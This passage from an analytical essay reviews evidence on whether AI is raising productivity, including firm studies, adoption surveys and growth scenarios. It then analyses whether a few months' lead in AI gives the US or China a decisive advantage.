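Output per hour grew about 2% over the same four quarters. Firms achieved this by buying more equipment and using it more intensively, with no sign of the better methods that TFP is meant to measure. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* similarly attributes the gains since 2022 to "better tools for workers". Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, also calculates that TFP fell in 2026, and told the Chinese news site that there had been no AI miracle. However, utilisation is difficult to estimate, and these figures end before the strong third quarter.

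If AI were behind the pickup, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries that use AI most. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption was especially high in professional services and finance. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sorts industries by how much of their work AI could affect and compares their output per hour. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes those two industries and the information industry, but the gap in growth between the groups has stayed fairly steady. I would give this test more weight than the national averages, because a general boom or slump should affect all the groups. It could still miss gains that show up in other industries, for example when a manufacturer benefits from better software.

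### Fast adoption, light use

Estimates of AI adoption in US workplaces vary widely and measure different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, and that about 41% of workers were using generative AI for their jobs that November. According to TechInformed, a third survey, of executives, implies that 78% of the labour force works for a firm that has adopted AI.

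These figures differ partly because they count different things. Suppose a law firm has 1,000 employees and 200 of them use AI. It adds one adopter to a count of firms, the same as a corner shop would. It adds 200 people to a count of workers who use AI, and 1,000 to a count of people whose employer has adopted it. The surveys also word their questions differently, and executives may not know what their staff are doing or may want to seem up to date.

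Executives in other rich countries give similar answers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in four countries and found that 69% of the businesses used AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. But that figure counts any use, and Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, also describe adoption as widespread but shallow. The executives they surveyed believed AI had raised productivity more than the measured gains showed.

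Any comparison with motors and computers depends on the date chosen for AI's start. Daly (2026) points out in *The AI Moment?* that ChatGPT appeared nearly 70 years after the field began. Counted from the 1950s, AI has been slower than electricity. Older kinds of AI, such as software that inspects products through a camera, were in commercial use long before ChatGPT. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that 22.8% of American manufacturing plants used some form of AI in 2021, though few relied on it heavily.

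Histories of the electric motor usually start with its first use in a factory, not with Faraday's discovery. The nearest equivalent for generative AI is the release of ChatGPT.

| Technology | Starting point | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | First factory motor, 1883 | Under 1% of the power for machinery after 6 years, 5% after 16 and 53% after 36 |
| Computers | Mainframes of about 1960 | 0.8% of the value of business equipment and buildings after 10 years, 1.8% after 25 |
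| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 41% of workers used it for their jobs after 3 years |

The last row overstates AI's adoption compared with the first two. Those rows measure how much of the technology businesses had installed, while the last counts anyone who uses AI, including an employee who has it tidy up one email a week. AI also had an easier start because people can use it on computers and internet connections they already have.

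Records of actual use come closer to measuring how deeply organisations have adopted AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined the accounts of organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large employers. The amount of text it produced for them grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that had already adopted it by June 2025. Business computing grew far more slowly between 1970 and 1993, when the stock of computers rose by at most 37% a year. However, a fourfold increase in text isn't a fourfold increase in useful work, and the paper did not try to estimate the effect on productivity. The researchers all work for OpenAI or were paid by it.

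Revenue is a better guide to value, because customers have to think the product is worth paying for. Carollo and colleagues report that the companies building AI models have grown extremely fast and, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. They are still a small part of the American economy. Computers also earned only a tiny share of business income in the decades before the boom of the 1990s.

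The first part of the adoption lag, the wait for users, has been very short for generative AI. Adoption surveys can't measure the second part, reorganisation, so the best evidence on it comes from inside firms.

### Factories that adopted AI early

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of firms. Working with the US Census Bureau, the researchers asked plant managers which machines and which tasks, from scheduling production to forecasting sales, relied on AI in 2021. They combined the answers into an index of AI use and compared plants that used more AI with plants that used less. A second dataset covered about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, which let them compare each firm with its own past. Both datasets predate generative AI.

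A plant one standard deviation higher on the index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after adjustment for its size, equipment, other digital technology and management. In the comparison of firms over time, the loss was about 2%. Better-run businesses usually adopt new technology sooner, which should make AI look more productive than it is, so a negative result is more convincing than a positive one of the same size would be.

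A third method produced an estimated productivity loss of 44%. McElheran and colleagues looked for a factor that made a plant more likely to use AI but had no other effect on its productivity. They chose whether the plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. The estimate applies only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on that factor, about 3% of the sample. These plants were often part of larger companies but had relatively little of their information in digital form.

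I wouldn't rely on the 44%. Managers who did not report a lack of expertise used only about 8% more AI than the others, so even a slight difference between the two groups of plants that had nothing to do with AI would look like a huge effect of AI. McElheran and colleagues checked for this in two types of plant where expertise made no difference to AI use. If their method works, expertise should not be linked to productivity in those plants, and they found no clear link. This makes the direction of the effect more credible but adds little support for its size.

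The losses were largest in plants at least 25 years old. Many of these had dropped routines that used to work well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that this explains about half of the older plants' loss. Factory owners who adopted electric motors had trouble because they kept too much of the old factory, whereas these plants seem to have discarded useful practices that never appeared in their accounts.

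The factories' J-curve therefore differs partly from the one in the economic model, where the early dip is only an error in the statistics. Some plants were destroying intangible capital they already had, which is a real loss. Other changes look more like investment. Plants that used more AI bought more robots, held more half-finished goods and employed fewer people, as one might expect while a plant rearranges its production line.

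Gains came later, as firms that were using AI in 2017 had faster growth in jobs, sales and output per hour over the next four years than firms that were not. Higher AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8%, while employment in the whole sector fell 1.5%. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per hour. But these figures cover only businesses that survived until 2021, so they exclude any that failed partly because of AI. They also don't show when the typical firm made up its early losses, or whether it had done so by 2021.

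Chinese evidence from the same period suggests that a firm's gains from AI depend on its industry as well as on the firm itself. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025) covers listed companies from 2016 to 2022. Investment in AI raised productivity mainly in fields where patents already combined AI with the field's own technology, and companies in other fields gained little even if their managers were keen on AI.

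### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company would judge success by counting pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

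Very little changed when the order went out, but output per engineer had nearly doubled by April 2026, ten months later. A developer's output rose by about 12% on starting to use AI, then kept rising with experience. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the increase. Engineers also didn't reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the added pull requests were larger than before.

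He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, using developers at the same company whose AI use hadn't changed to allow for company-wide trends. This accounts for early adopters already being far more productive, but not for developers choosing when to start and how much to use the tools. Someone might start using AI heavily in the same month as moving to an easier project, for example. With the strictest controls, AI use accounts for a 1.5-fold increase, so some of the doubling may have had other causes.

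The company was close to an ideal case. It already favoured AI and paid for the tools without limiting their use, so He and colleagues regard their result as nearer to an upper bound than to an average. Even there, the gains came mostly in collections of code started since 2022 and hardly appeared in older ones, which, like old factories, seem to have been hard to adapt.

Each reviewer also had to handle twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Within months, automated checks covered more of the code than human reviewers did. The company did not have to undo changes any more often than before, which is reassuring, but some software faults take years to surface. A count of code changes also does not show whether customers got twice as much from the product.

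*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026), a study of American banks, provides much weaker evidence. It estimates that adopting generative AI cut banks' return on equity by 4.28 percentage points, and attributes the fall to a J-curve. The study counts a bank as an adopter if its financial filings mention certain AI terms, so it may include banks that only talk about AI and miss some that use it without mentioning it. Another weakness is that return on equity measures profitability, which can fall for reasons unrelated to productivity.

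### Why a faster task need not make a more productive company

Some of the best evidence that AI can make people more productive comes from customer support. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) describes a large field study in which an AI assistant raised support workers' productivity by about 14% on average. Novices gained much more, while the most experienced workers gained little. The work was standardised and its results were easy to judge, so the assistant could quickly pass on the methods of the best staff.

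Now imagine a company whose support staff account for 5% of its working hours. If they get through 14% more work per hour, the company can answer the same number of customers with fewer hours:

hours saved = 5% × (1 − 1/1.14) ≈ 0.6% of the company's total

A strong result on one task amounts to a small gain for the company. The company gets even that gain only if it finds other work for the people whose time was saved, or employs fewer of them. Ten free minutes scattered through an afternoon benefit the worker but don't increase output.

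Another limit is work that AI doesn't speed up. If a company writes code twice as fast but tests it at the old speed, finished code waits to be tested. Soto and colleagues mention such bottlenecks as one reason gains in experiments haven't appeared in the national figures.

Frey thinks checking will be the main bottleneck. A spreadsheet does its sums reliably, but generative AI can produce a plausible answer that is wrong, and someone who understands the subject has to find the error. He cites a randomised trial in which experienced programmers, working on software they knew well, took about 19% longer when they could use AI. They spent much of their time writing instructions, waiting for answers and correcting them. In other controlled experiments listed by He and colleagues, programmers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster with AI.

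The slowdown is real evidence about the tools of early 2025, but AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The software company that He and colleagues studied also weakens Frey's argument. Checking became a bottleneck there, and the company responded by automating much of it. A law firm or a hospital may be unable to do the same, because a named person has to take responsibility for the result.

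### A J-curve, a weak effect or a shorter lag?

A small national effect has three possible explanations. Firms may still be reorganising, AI may not help much, or AI may bring large gains soon after firms start using it seriously, but few may have started.

| Observation | J-curve | Weak effect | Much shorter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories lost productivity at first and grew faster later | Fits | Fits badly | Fits badly |
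| Adjusted TFP fell in the year to mid-2026 | Fits in part | Fits | Fits only if few firms use AI seriously |
| Industries exposed to AI aren't pulling away | Fits | Fits | Fits only if few firms use AI seriously |
| Programmers nearly doubled their code changes in ten months | Fits in part | Fits badly | Fits |
| Executives report larger gains than the measured ones | Fits | Fits | Neutral |

The J-curve alone probably can't explain the weak TFP figures. If true TFP had grown by 1% in the year to mid-2026, unrecorded investment would have had to rise by about 1.4% of total output over that year to produce a measured fall of 0.4%. Spending on data centres doesn't count towards that rise, because the national accounts already record buildings and computers. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so it seems unlikely that they increased their unrecorded investment in it by so much.

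Furman's description of American firms is still consistent with a smaller J-curve. Some have assigned people to find uses for AI but have no results yet, so their productivity has fallen. Most haven't used it on any significant scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and have gained a lot. The average productivity gain across these groups would be close to zero even if AI were very useful to the last group.

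The economist Daron Acemoglu, the best-known advocate of a weak effect, argued in 2024 that, given the tasks AI could perform, "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). That estimate depended on what models could do at the time, and according to Soto and colleagues, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every several months. Light use would also keep the national effect small however capable AI is, so national figures can't settle the matter. Evidence from heavy users is more useful, and in software it counts against a weak effect.

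Other industries may not move as fast as software. The case for a much shorter lag rests heavily on one company that chose its own measure of output, in the industry where AI is strongest. The factories needed years, although they were using older and less capable AI. I think the most likely outcome is a delay of months in new software and years in old plants, with most of the economy in between. Even the software company took ten months to approach its target, more than twice as long as DeepSeek took to release a reasoning model after OpenAI released its first.

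## Could AI shorten the delay by doing the reorganising itself?

AI may supply some of its own complementary investment, because it can write software, plan schedules and teach staff a new procedure. This is the main economic objection to using electricity and computers as a guide to AI. Engineers and managers had to design the single-storey factories that made electric motors worth buying, and it took them decades. At the bakery that began taking orders online, AI could now draft the new baking schedule and a training guide in minutes. It couldn't build the packing table, and the bakers would still need a few mornings to get used to the new routine.

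*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that every earlier technology complemented human thinking, while AI emulates it. It therefore doubts that electricity is the right comparison. But it concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion", since slow institutions can delay even a technology unlike any before it. How far AI shortens the adoption lag depends on how much of the reorganising it can do.

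### Three routes to a shorter delay

An employer could give AI an existing job, where it would read the same emails and use the same software as its human colleagues. This would need little new investment beyond the AI itself. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, reports that people delegate whole tasks to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in about half of their conversations on its website. The share is about three quarters when companies build Claude into their own software.

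The total is still small. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected about 14% of the economy's work, and that people used it about 10% of the times they did that work:

0.14 × 0.10 = 1.4% of all work

The 10% is a judgement based on surveys of how many firms use AI at all. Even if the true figure were 20%, AI workers would not yet have taken over much ordinary office work. RAND estimates that by 2045 an economy in which AI fully replaces workers would be three times as large as one in which it only assists them. That gives employers a reason to want AI workers, but the estimate assumes successful deployment, which is the point in dispute.

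Entrepreneurs could also build new firms around AI. These would have no old system to replace, like the small Japanese workshops that went straight from hand looms to electric ones. The evidence for this route is indirect. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the gains came mostly in code started since 2022, and McElheran and colleagues found faster growth among younger factories that used AI. In a survey by Korinek and colleagues, 19% of American adults thought AI could already run a small online business with no employees, and 52% expected this by 2030, but the survey didn't track actual firms. A new firm must also win customers from established ones, and in banking or medicine it needs a licence first.

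The third route, in which AI redesigns an old firm, would undermine the historical analogy most, because old firms caused so much of the delay with motors. The best example is again He and colleagues' software company, where AI created a bottleneck in code review and then helped to remove it, although the older code hardly benefited. Old organisations also depend on unwritten routines. McElheran and colleagues think older factories lost some of these when they adopted AI, and an AI planner that knows only the written procedures could easily discard them too.

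### The slowest steps set the pace

Suppose a hospital needs ten months to introduce a new way of admitting patients. Writing software, planning shifts and preparing training take eight months, and staff practice and safety checks take the other two. If AI does the first 80% instantly, the hospital still needs two months:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 times

Making the AI even better at software and planning would not save any more time. By the same calculation, a reorganisation that used to take ten years would take two. To finish it in three months, AI would have to make 97.5% of the process instantaneous.

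The calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the remaining ones take as long as before. The software company example shows that the second assumption can be wrong. But some steps are hard to automate for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

One reason is that physical equipment takes time to build. Korinek and colleagues assume that investment responds to AI faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, because computing equipment takes only a year or two to build and investors worldwide finance it. In their most extreme scenario, American GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. If investment responds much more slowly, the gain falls to 21%. A navy that needs a new shipyard can't count on building it in a year or two.

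People must also check the work and take responsibility for it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the scenarios, uses a nurse's job as an example. AI may record a patient's vital signs and order supplies, but it can't bathe the patient. The nurse may also get new work, such as reviewing a care plan AI has proposed. Reorganising around AI can therefore create slow tasks as well as remove them.

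Law and trust may take longer still. A hospital can't let AI prescribe drugs unsupervised until the law allows it, and regulators may reasonably want to see years of results first. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered regulation, production bottlenecks and seven other objections to AI speeding up economic growth about tenfold, and concluded that these objections did not decisively rule it out. Even if they are right, regulation could still delay such growth by a decade.

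Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the slow-step argument to the whole economy. They call the slow tasks "weak links" and combine the outputs of all tasks, Yᵢ, as follows:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of that one task.

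Jones and Tonetti's model includes a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas, which produce more automation. Even so, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These dates are much less certain than the mechanism. They rely on estimates of which tasks firms had automated in each year, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic".

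Other forecasters expect the weak links to matter less, or to disappear sooner. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% in 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, because the blogger expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

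Weak links limit how far output can rise, but not how fast it gets there. If the steps that take up 30% of a process's time become instantaneous, the process runs 1.43 times as fast. An economy that made that 43% gain in three years would grow by nearly 13% a year, then slow down again. Weak links therefore don't rule out a short boom, and whether one happens depends on the pace of automation.

### Growth of 5% or 15%?

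In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas answer "probably not". They consider growth of 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Both economists say that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, but they doubt that it will quickly lead to an explosion in output.

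They suggest thinking about the size of the economy before its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in the same time. Many people who find 16.6% growth plausible might hesitate to predict that Americans will be ten times as rich in 2041.

Moll has also bet $40,000 against $10,000 that American GDP per person will not grow by 15% in any one-year period before the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) excludes recoveries from recessions. At those odds, the other side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. But Moll would win even if growth reached 12%, so winning would not prove his baseline right.

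The Anthropic Institute's scenarios cover a shorter period, from 2026 to 2030. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
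| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The substantial scenario is close to Moll and Imas's baseline, so the real disagreement is about the extreme one. A simple formula shows which assumptions matter most:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of work affected × how often people use AI × gain each time

In the extreme scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 14%. (The 0.8 is the natural logarithm of 2.2, because productivity becomes 2.2 times as high.) Additional equipment then raises output further. If people used the same powerful AI only as often as in the modest scenario, the gain would fall to 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 5%, much closer to the substantial scenario's 3% than to 14%.

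The 60% is an assumption that Korinek and colleagues chose partly with historical lags in mind, including those in David's 1990 article. Their model doesn't represent the work of reorganising a firm, so it can show what would follow if AI shortened the adoption lag, but not whether AI will do so. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek says that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

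Economists who use similar formulas with different inputs get very different estimates of AI's effect on total factor productivity. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares them. Acemoglu's inputs give a gain of 0.66% over ten years, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's give 6.8% over the same period, and the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario gives 13.4% in six years.

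Moll and Imas list five conditions that must all hold for double-digit growth. The extreme scenario assumes that some of them hold and does not require others.

| Moll and Imas's condition | How the extreme scenario treats it |
|---|---|
| Fast automation across the economy | Assumes it for office and professional work, but not for physical work |
| Continued high spending on what AI automates | Lets some spending shift to the tasks that people still do |
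| Buyers for the output, and firms willing to invest | Assumes enough buyers and a 56% larger capital stock |
| No AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value | Leaves such incidents out |
| Explosive technological growth from automated research | Adds very little growth from this directly |

The two sides disagree most about the first condition, and not about weak links, which both models include. Charles Jones co-wrote both the weak-links paper and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, and he joined Anthropic as a paid employee in June 2026. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that weak links slow AI's effects without eliminating them, and that growth could eventually exceed 5% a year. The weak-links paper and the scenarios differ mainly in how soon AI takes over a large part of the work.

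The third condition is harder to judge. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output, and that the shrinking consumer market could leave too little return on further AI innovation. The Anthropic Institute's model can't test this because it leaves out the possibility that lost jobs reduce demand.

The last condition is partly built into the scenario's inputs. Automated research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, but Korinek and colleagues say that the productivity gain they assume for each task already includes any gains from self-improving AI. Anthropic's guide says the extreme scenario would probably require such AI and rapid adoption. Some of the economists who reviewed the model thought this scenario was better treated as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario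 already understated what was visible in the data, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

A double-digit boom by 2030 therefore needs both much better AI and much faster reorganisation. Recent progress makes the better AI more believable, but there is much less evidence for faster reorganisation, and most of it comes from software.

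### Signs that the lag is shrinking

More argument may not settle this question. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, perhaps because they start from different beliefs. Measurements should be more useful. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* recommends watching which assumptions hold in the real economy, including those about how much institutional friction limits what AI can do.

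The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios provide one test of whether AI is shortening the delay. In each, people start by using AI 10% of the time for the work it affects, and that share follows an S-shaped curve to its 2030 value. By mid-2028 it would be about 15% in the modest scenario, 24% in the substantial one and 33% in the extreme one. Surveys would have to ask how much of each task people do with AI, because a count of firms that use it would not distinguish the scenarios.

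Wider use of AI shows only that people start using it quickly. To find out whether reorganisation has become faster, researchers could compare similar firms that started at different times. If AI is supplying its own complementary investment, a firm that starts in 2027 should reach a given productivity gain in fewer months than a similar firm that started in 2025, and should spend less on consultants, training and new software. Output per hour should also begin to grow faster in industries that use AI heavily than in other industries, which has not clearly happened so far.

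The most convincing evidence that AI can shorten the delay would come from old organisations, such as a hospital or a forty-year-old car plant that used AI to reorganise in months without more errors or accidents afterwards. Another young software company that doubled its output would be weaker evidence, because such firms have little to replace and can test most of their work on a computer.

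## When does a slow payoff make a short lead indecisive?

People who doubt that a few months could be decisive often argue as follows:

1. AI's large economic and military payoffs will take many years to arrive.
2. The leading country's models are only a few months ahead of its rival's.
3. Therefore the lead won't settle a contest between them.

A slow payoff isn't enough to show that a short lead is indecisive. Suppose two countries each have to wait ten years to gain anything from AI, and one starts six months before the other. If the payoff then arrives all at once, the first country will have the full benefit for six months while its rival has none. The argument needs at least two more premises. The payoff must rise gradually, so that six months' difference in timing makes only a small difference in power, and the leader must be unable to use that difference to stop its rival from catching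 up.

### Four stages between a model and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the argument. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from a new model to its effects on society into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. In an example from Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review each other's work, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and getting most law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

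In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, which has the same title as the essay, Narayanan matched each stage to its own kind of evidence. Benchmarks, which are standard tests, measure methods. Trials measure how much products help people, surveys measure early use, and economic statistics measure adaptation. A model that passes the bar exam has done well at the first stage, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

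In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor applied this scheme to the contest between the United States and China. They expect rivals to match new models quickly, because hundreds of thousands of people understand the technology and most of them work for private companies, which can't keep secrets on that scale. They expect economies to take decades to adopt AI, so it would matter little to be "ahead by a matter of months in a game of decades". Following Ding, they think the country that adopts AI better will gain more than the one that invents it first. But they set military AI aside in a footnote, so their conclusion about great powers rests on economic adoption alone.

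Reasoning models fit both expectations. DeepSeek, a foreign competitor, copied the method and released its own model four months after OpenAI did, long before most of OpenAI's customers had tried one. Almost a year after OpenAI's release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using a reasoning model on any given day, according to a September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology. But use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to longer reasoning automatically, so a product change removed much of a delay that had looked like slow human habit.

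### Two adoption curves, six months apart

How much a lead is worth depends on how fast adoption spreads once it gets going. Suppose two countries adopt AI along identical S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the holdouts remain. The usual formula for such a curve is:

share using AI = 1 / (1 + e^(−rt))

Here t is the time in years since half of the potential users adopted, and r sets the steepness. If adoption takes T years to go from 10% to 90%, then r = ln 81 / T, because the odds of having adopted rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. The follower's curve is the same but L years later. The gap between them is largest when the leader is as far above 50% as the follower is below it, and at that moment:

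largest gap = tanh(rL/4)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x), almost equals x when x is small and never exceeds 1. With a 20-year spread, r is 4.39 / 20 ≈ 0.22, so a six-month lead gives a gap of tanh(0.0275), or about 3 percentage points.

| Years from 10% to 90% adoption | Largest gap, 3-month lead | Largest gap, 6-month lead | Largest gap, 12-month lead | Time the 6-month leader's gap stays above half its peak |
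|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points | 16 years |
| 5 | 5 points | 11 points | 22 points | 4 years |
| 2 | 14 points | 27 points | 50 points | 20 months |
| 0.5 | 50 points | 80 points | 98 points | 7 months |

A delay before adoption begins would move both curves to the right without changing any number in the table. A two-year spread gives the same 27 points whether it begins tomorrow or in ten years.

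Electric motors supplied 5% of the power for American factory machinery in 1899 and 78% in 1929, a pace at which going from 10% to 90% takes about 31 years. A six-month lead in adopting motors would have put a country less than 2 percentage points ahead. A lead of ten to fifteen years, like America's over Britain, would have meant a gap of 34 to 48 points if Britain had followed the same curve.

A six-month lead is worth six months of full adoption in total, whether adoption is fast or slow. Slow adoption spreads this advantage over decades, while fast adoption concentrates it in a year or two. A country that mainly wants to be richer might care only about the total, but one that wants to coerce a rival needs a large gap at one moment.

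The model assumes that each curve keeps the same steepness throughout, but real adoption may not. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from gradual effects to the conclusion that AI resembles past technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. If AI begins to do much of the reorganising itself, adoption could speed up partway through, and the early years would be a poor guide to the size of the gap.

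### The marathon

Countries adopt technology at different speeds, and that difference can easily outweigh a short lead. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) criticises American security circles for seeing the contest as a sprint to AGI and calls it an "AI diffusion marathon" instead.

Suppose the leader takes 20 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. Its rival reaches 10% six months later but takes 15 years to get from there to 90%. The rival overtakes the leader two years after the leader passed 10%, and its lead peaks at about 15 percentage points. That is more than five times the largest gap the six-month lead could have produced if both had taken 20 years.

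*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) borrows Ding's idea of a sprint followed by a marathon and adds losses from accidents. Reaching an AI threshold first starts a stream of benefits rather than delivering an immediate prize, and failures and misuse of AI systems offset some of those benefits. A country that loses the sprint could therefore come out ahead if it has fewer or less damaging accidents. In the adoption model, a leader with a six-month head start would lose its whole advantage if its losses from accidents exceeded its rival's by six months of full benefits. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, and he doesn't estimate how likely such losses are.

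A marathon is a good comparison for economic growth, except that governments can attack their rivals or cut off their supplies.

### Could the leader stop its rival?

The percentages in the table measure adoption, and power may not rise in proportion to it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper informed by interviews with senior security officials, distinguishes two extreme cases. In one, AI improves gently as countries put more resources into it, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In the other, it improves abruptly, and a small lead could be decisive. The paper also considers "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas, such as hacking, and ordinary elsewhere.

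One of their examples of an abrupt effect concerns military planning. Suppose a planner has to think eight decisions ahead to see that an attractive move is a trap. An AI that can think eight decisions ahead will avoid the trap, but one that can think only seven ahead will fall into it. Two planners that are almost equal by most measures could therefore get very different results. The effect is less reliable in a real war, because hidden information and bad luck limit how far ahead anyone can plan.

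Even a large gap is decisive only if the leader uses it before it closes. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting win would require disabling the rival permanently. The leader would have to conquer it, destroy its ability to do AI research and keep watch afterwards, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force submission. With a two-year spread, the leader has at least half of its peak advantage for about 20 months. That is very little time to subdue a nuclear-armed great power by ordinary military means, and a 27-point lead in AI use may not persuade a government to try.

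Slowing the rival down is much easier. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with supporters of American export controls on AI chips that the controls add no more than a few months to the lead. If adoption takes 20 years, extending a three-month lead to six months raises the largest gap from about 1 point to 3, which hardly seems worthwhile. If adoption takes two years, the same extension raises the gap from 14 points to 27. People who agree on how many months export controls add may therefore still disagree about the controls, because they differ on how much a month matters.

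Pruet and colleagues consider a follower that is permanently behind and must choose between waiting and trying to cripple the leader's AI programme. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, waiting harms the follower less than a war would. But if it expects the leader to gain a decisive advantage suddenly, attacking early may seem less harmful than waiting. The follower has to decide before it knows which will happen, so a short lead could start a war even if it would never have been decisive.

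### How long is the lead now?

Most public estimates compare closed models, which companies run on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese, so the comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, based on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

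| Date of estimate | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | General | About 3 months | Raschka |

These estimates depend on the tests used. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, so public benchmarks probably make followers look closer than they are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* also shows the general lag on the index that Raschka used shrinking from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half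 months by mid-2026.

AI can also improve a lot in a few months. The average gap Epoch AI found in early 2026 was about as large as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

### How rivals copy models, and what they can't see

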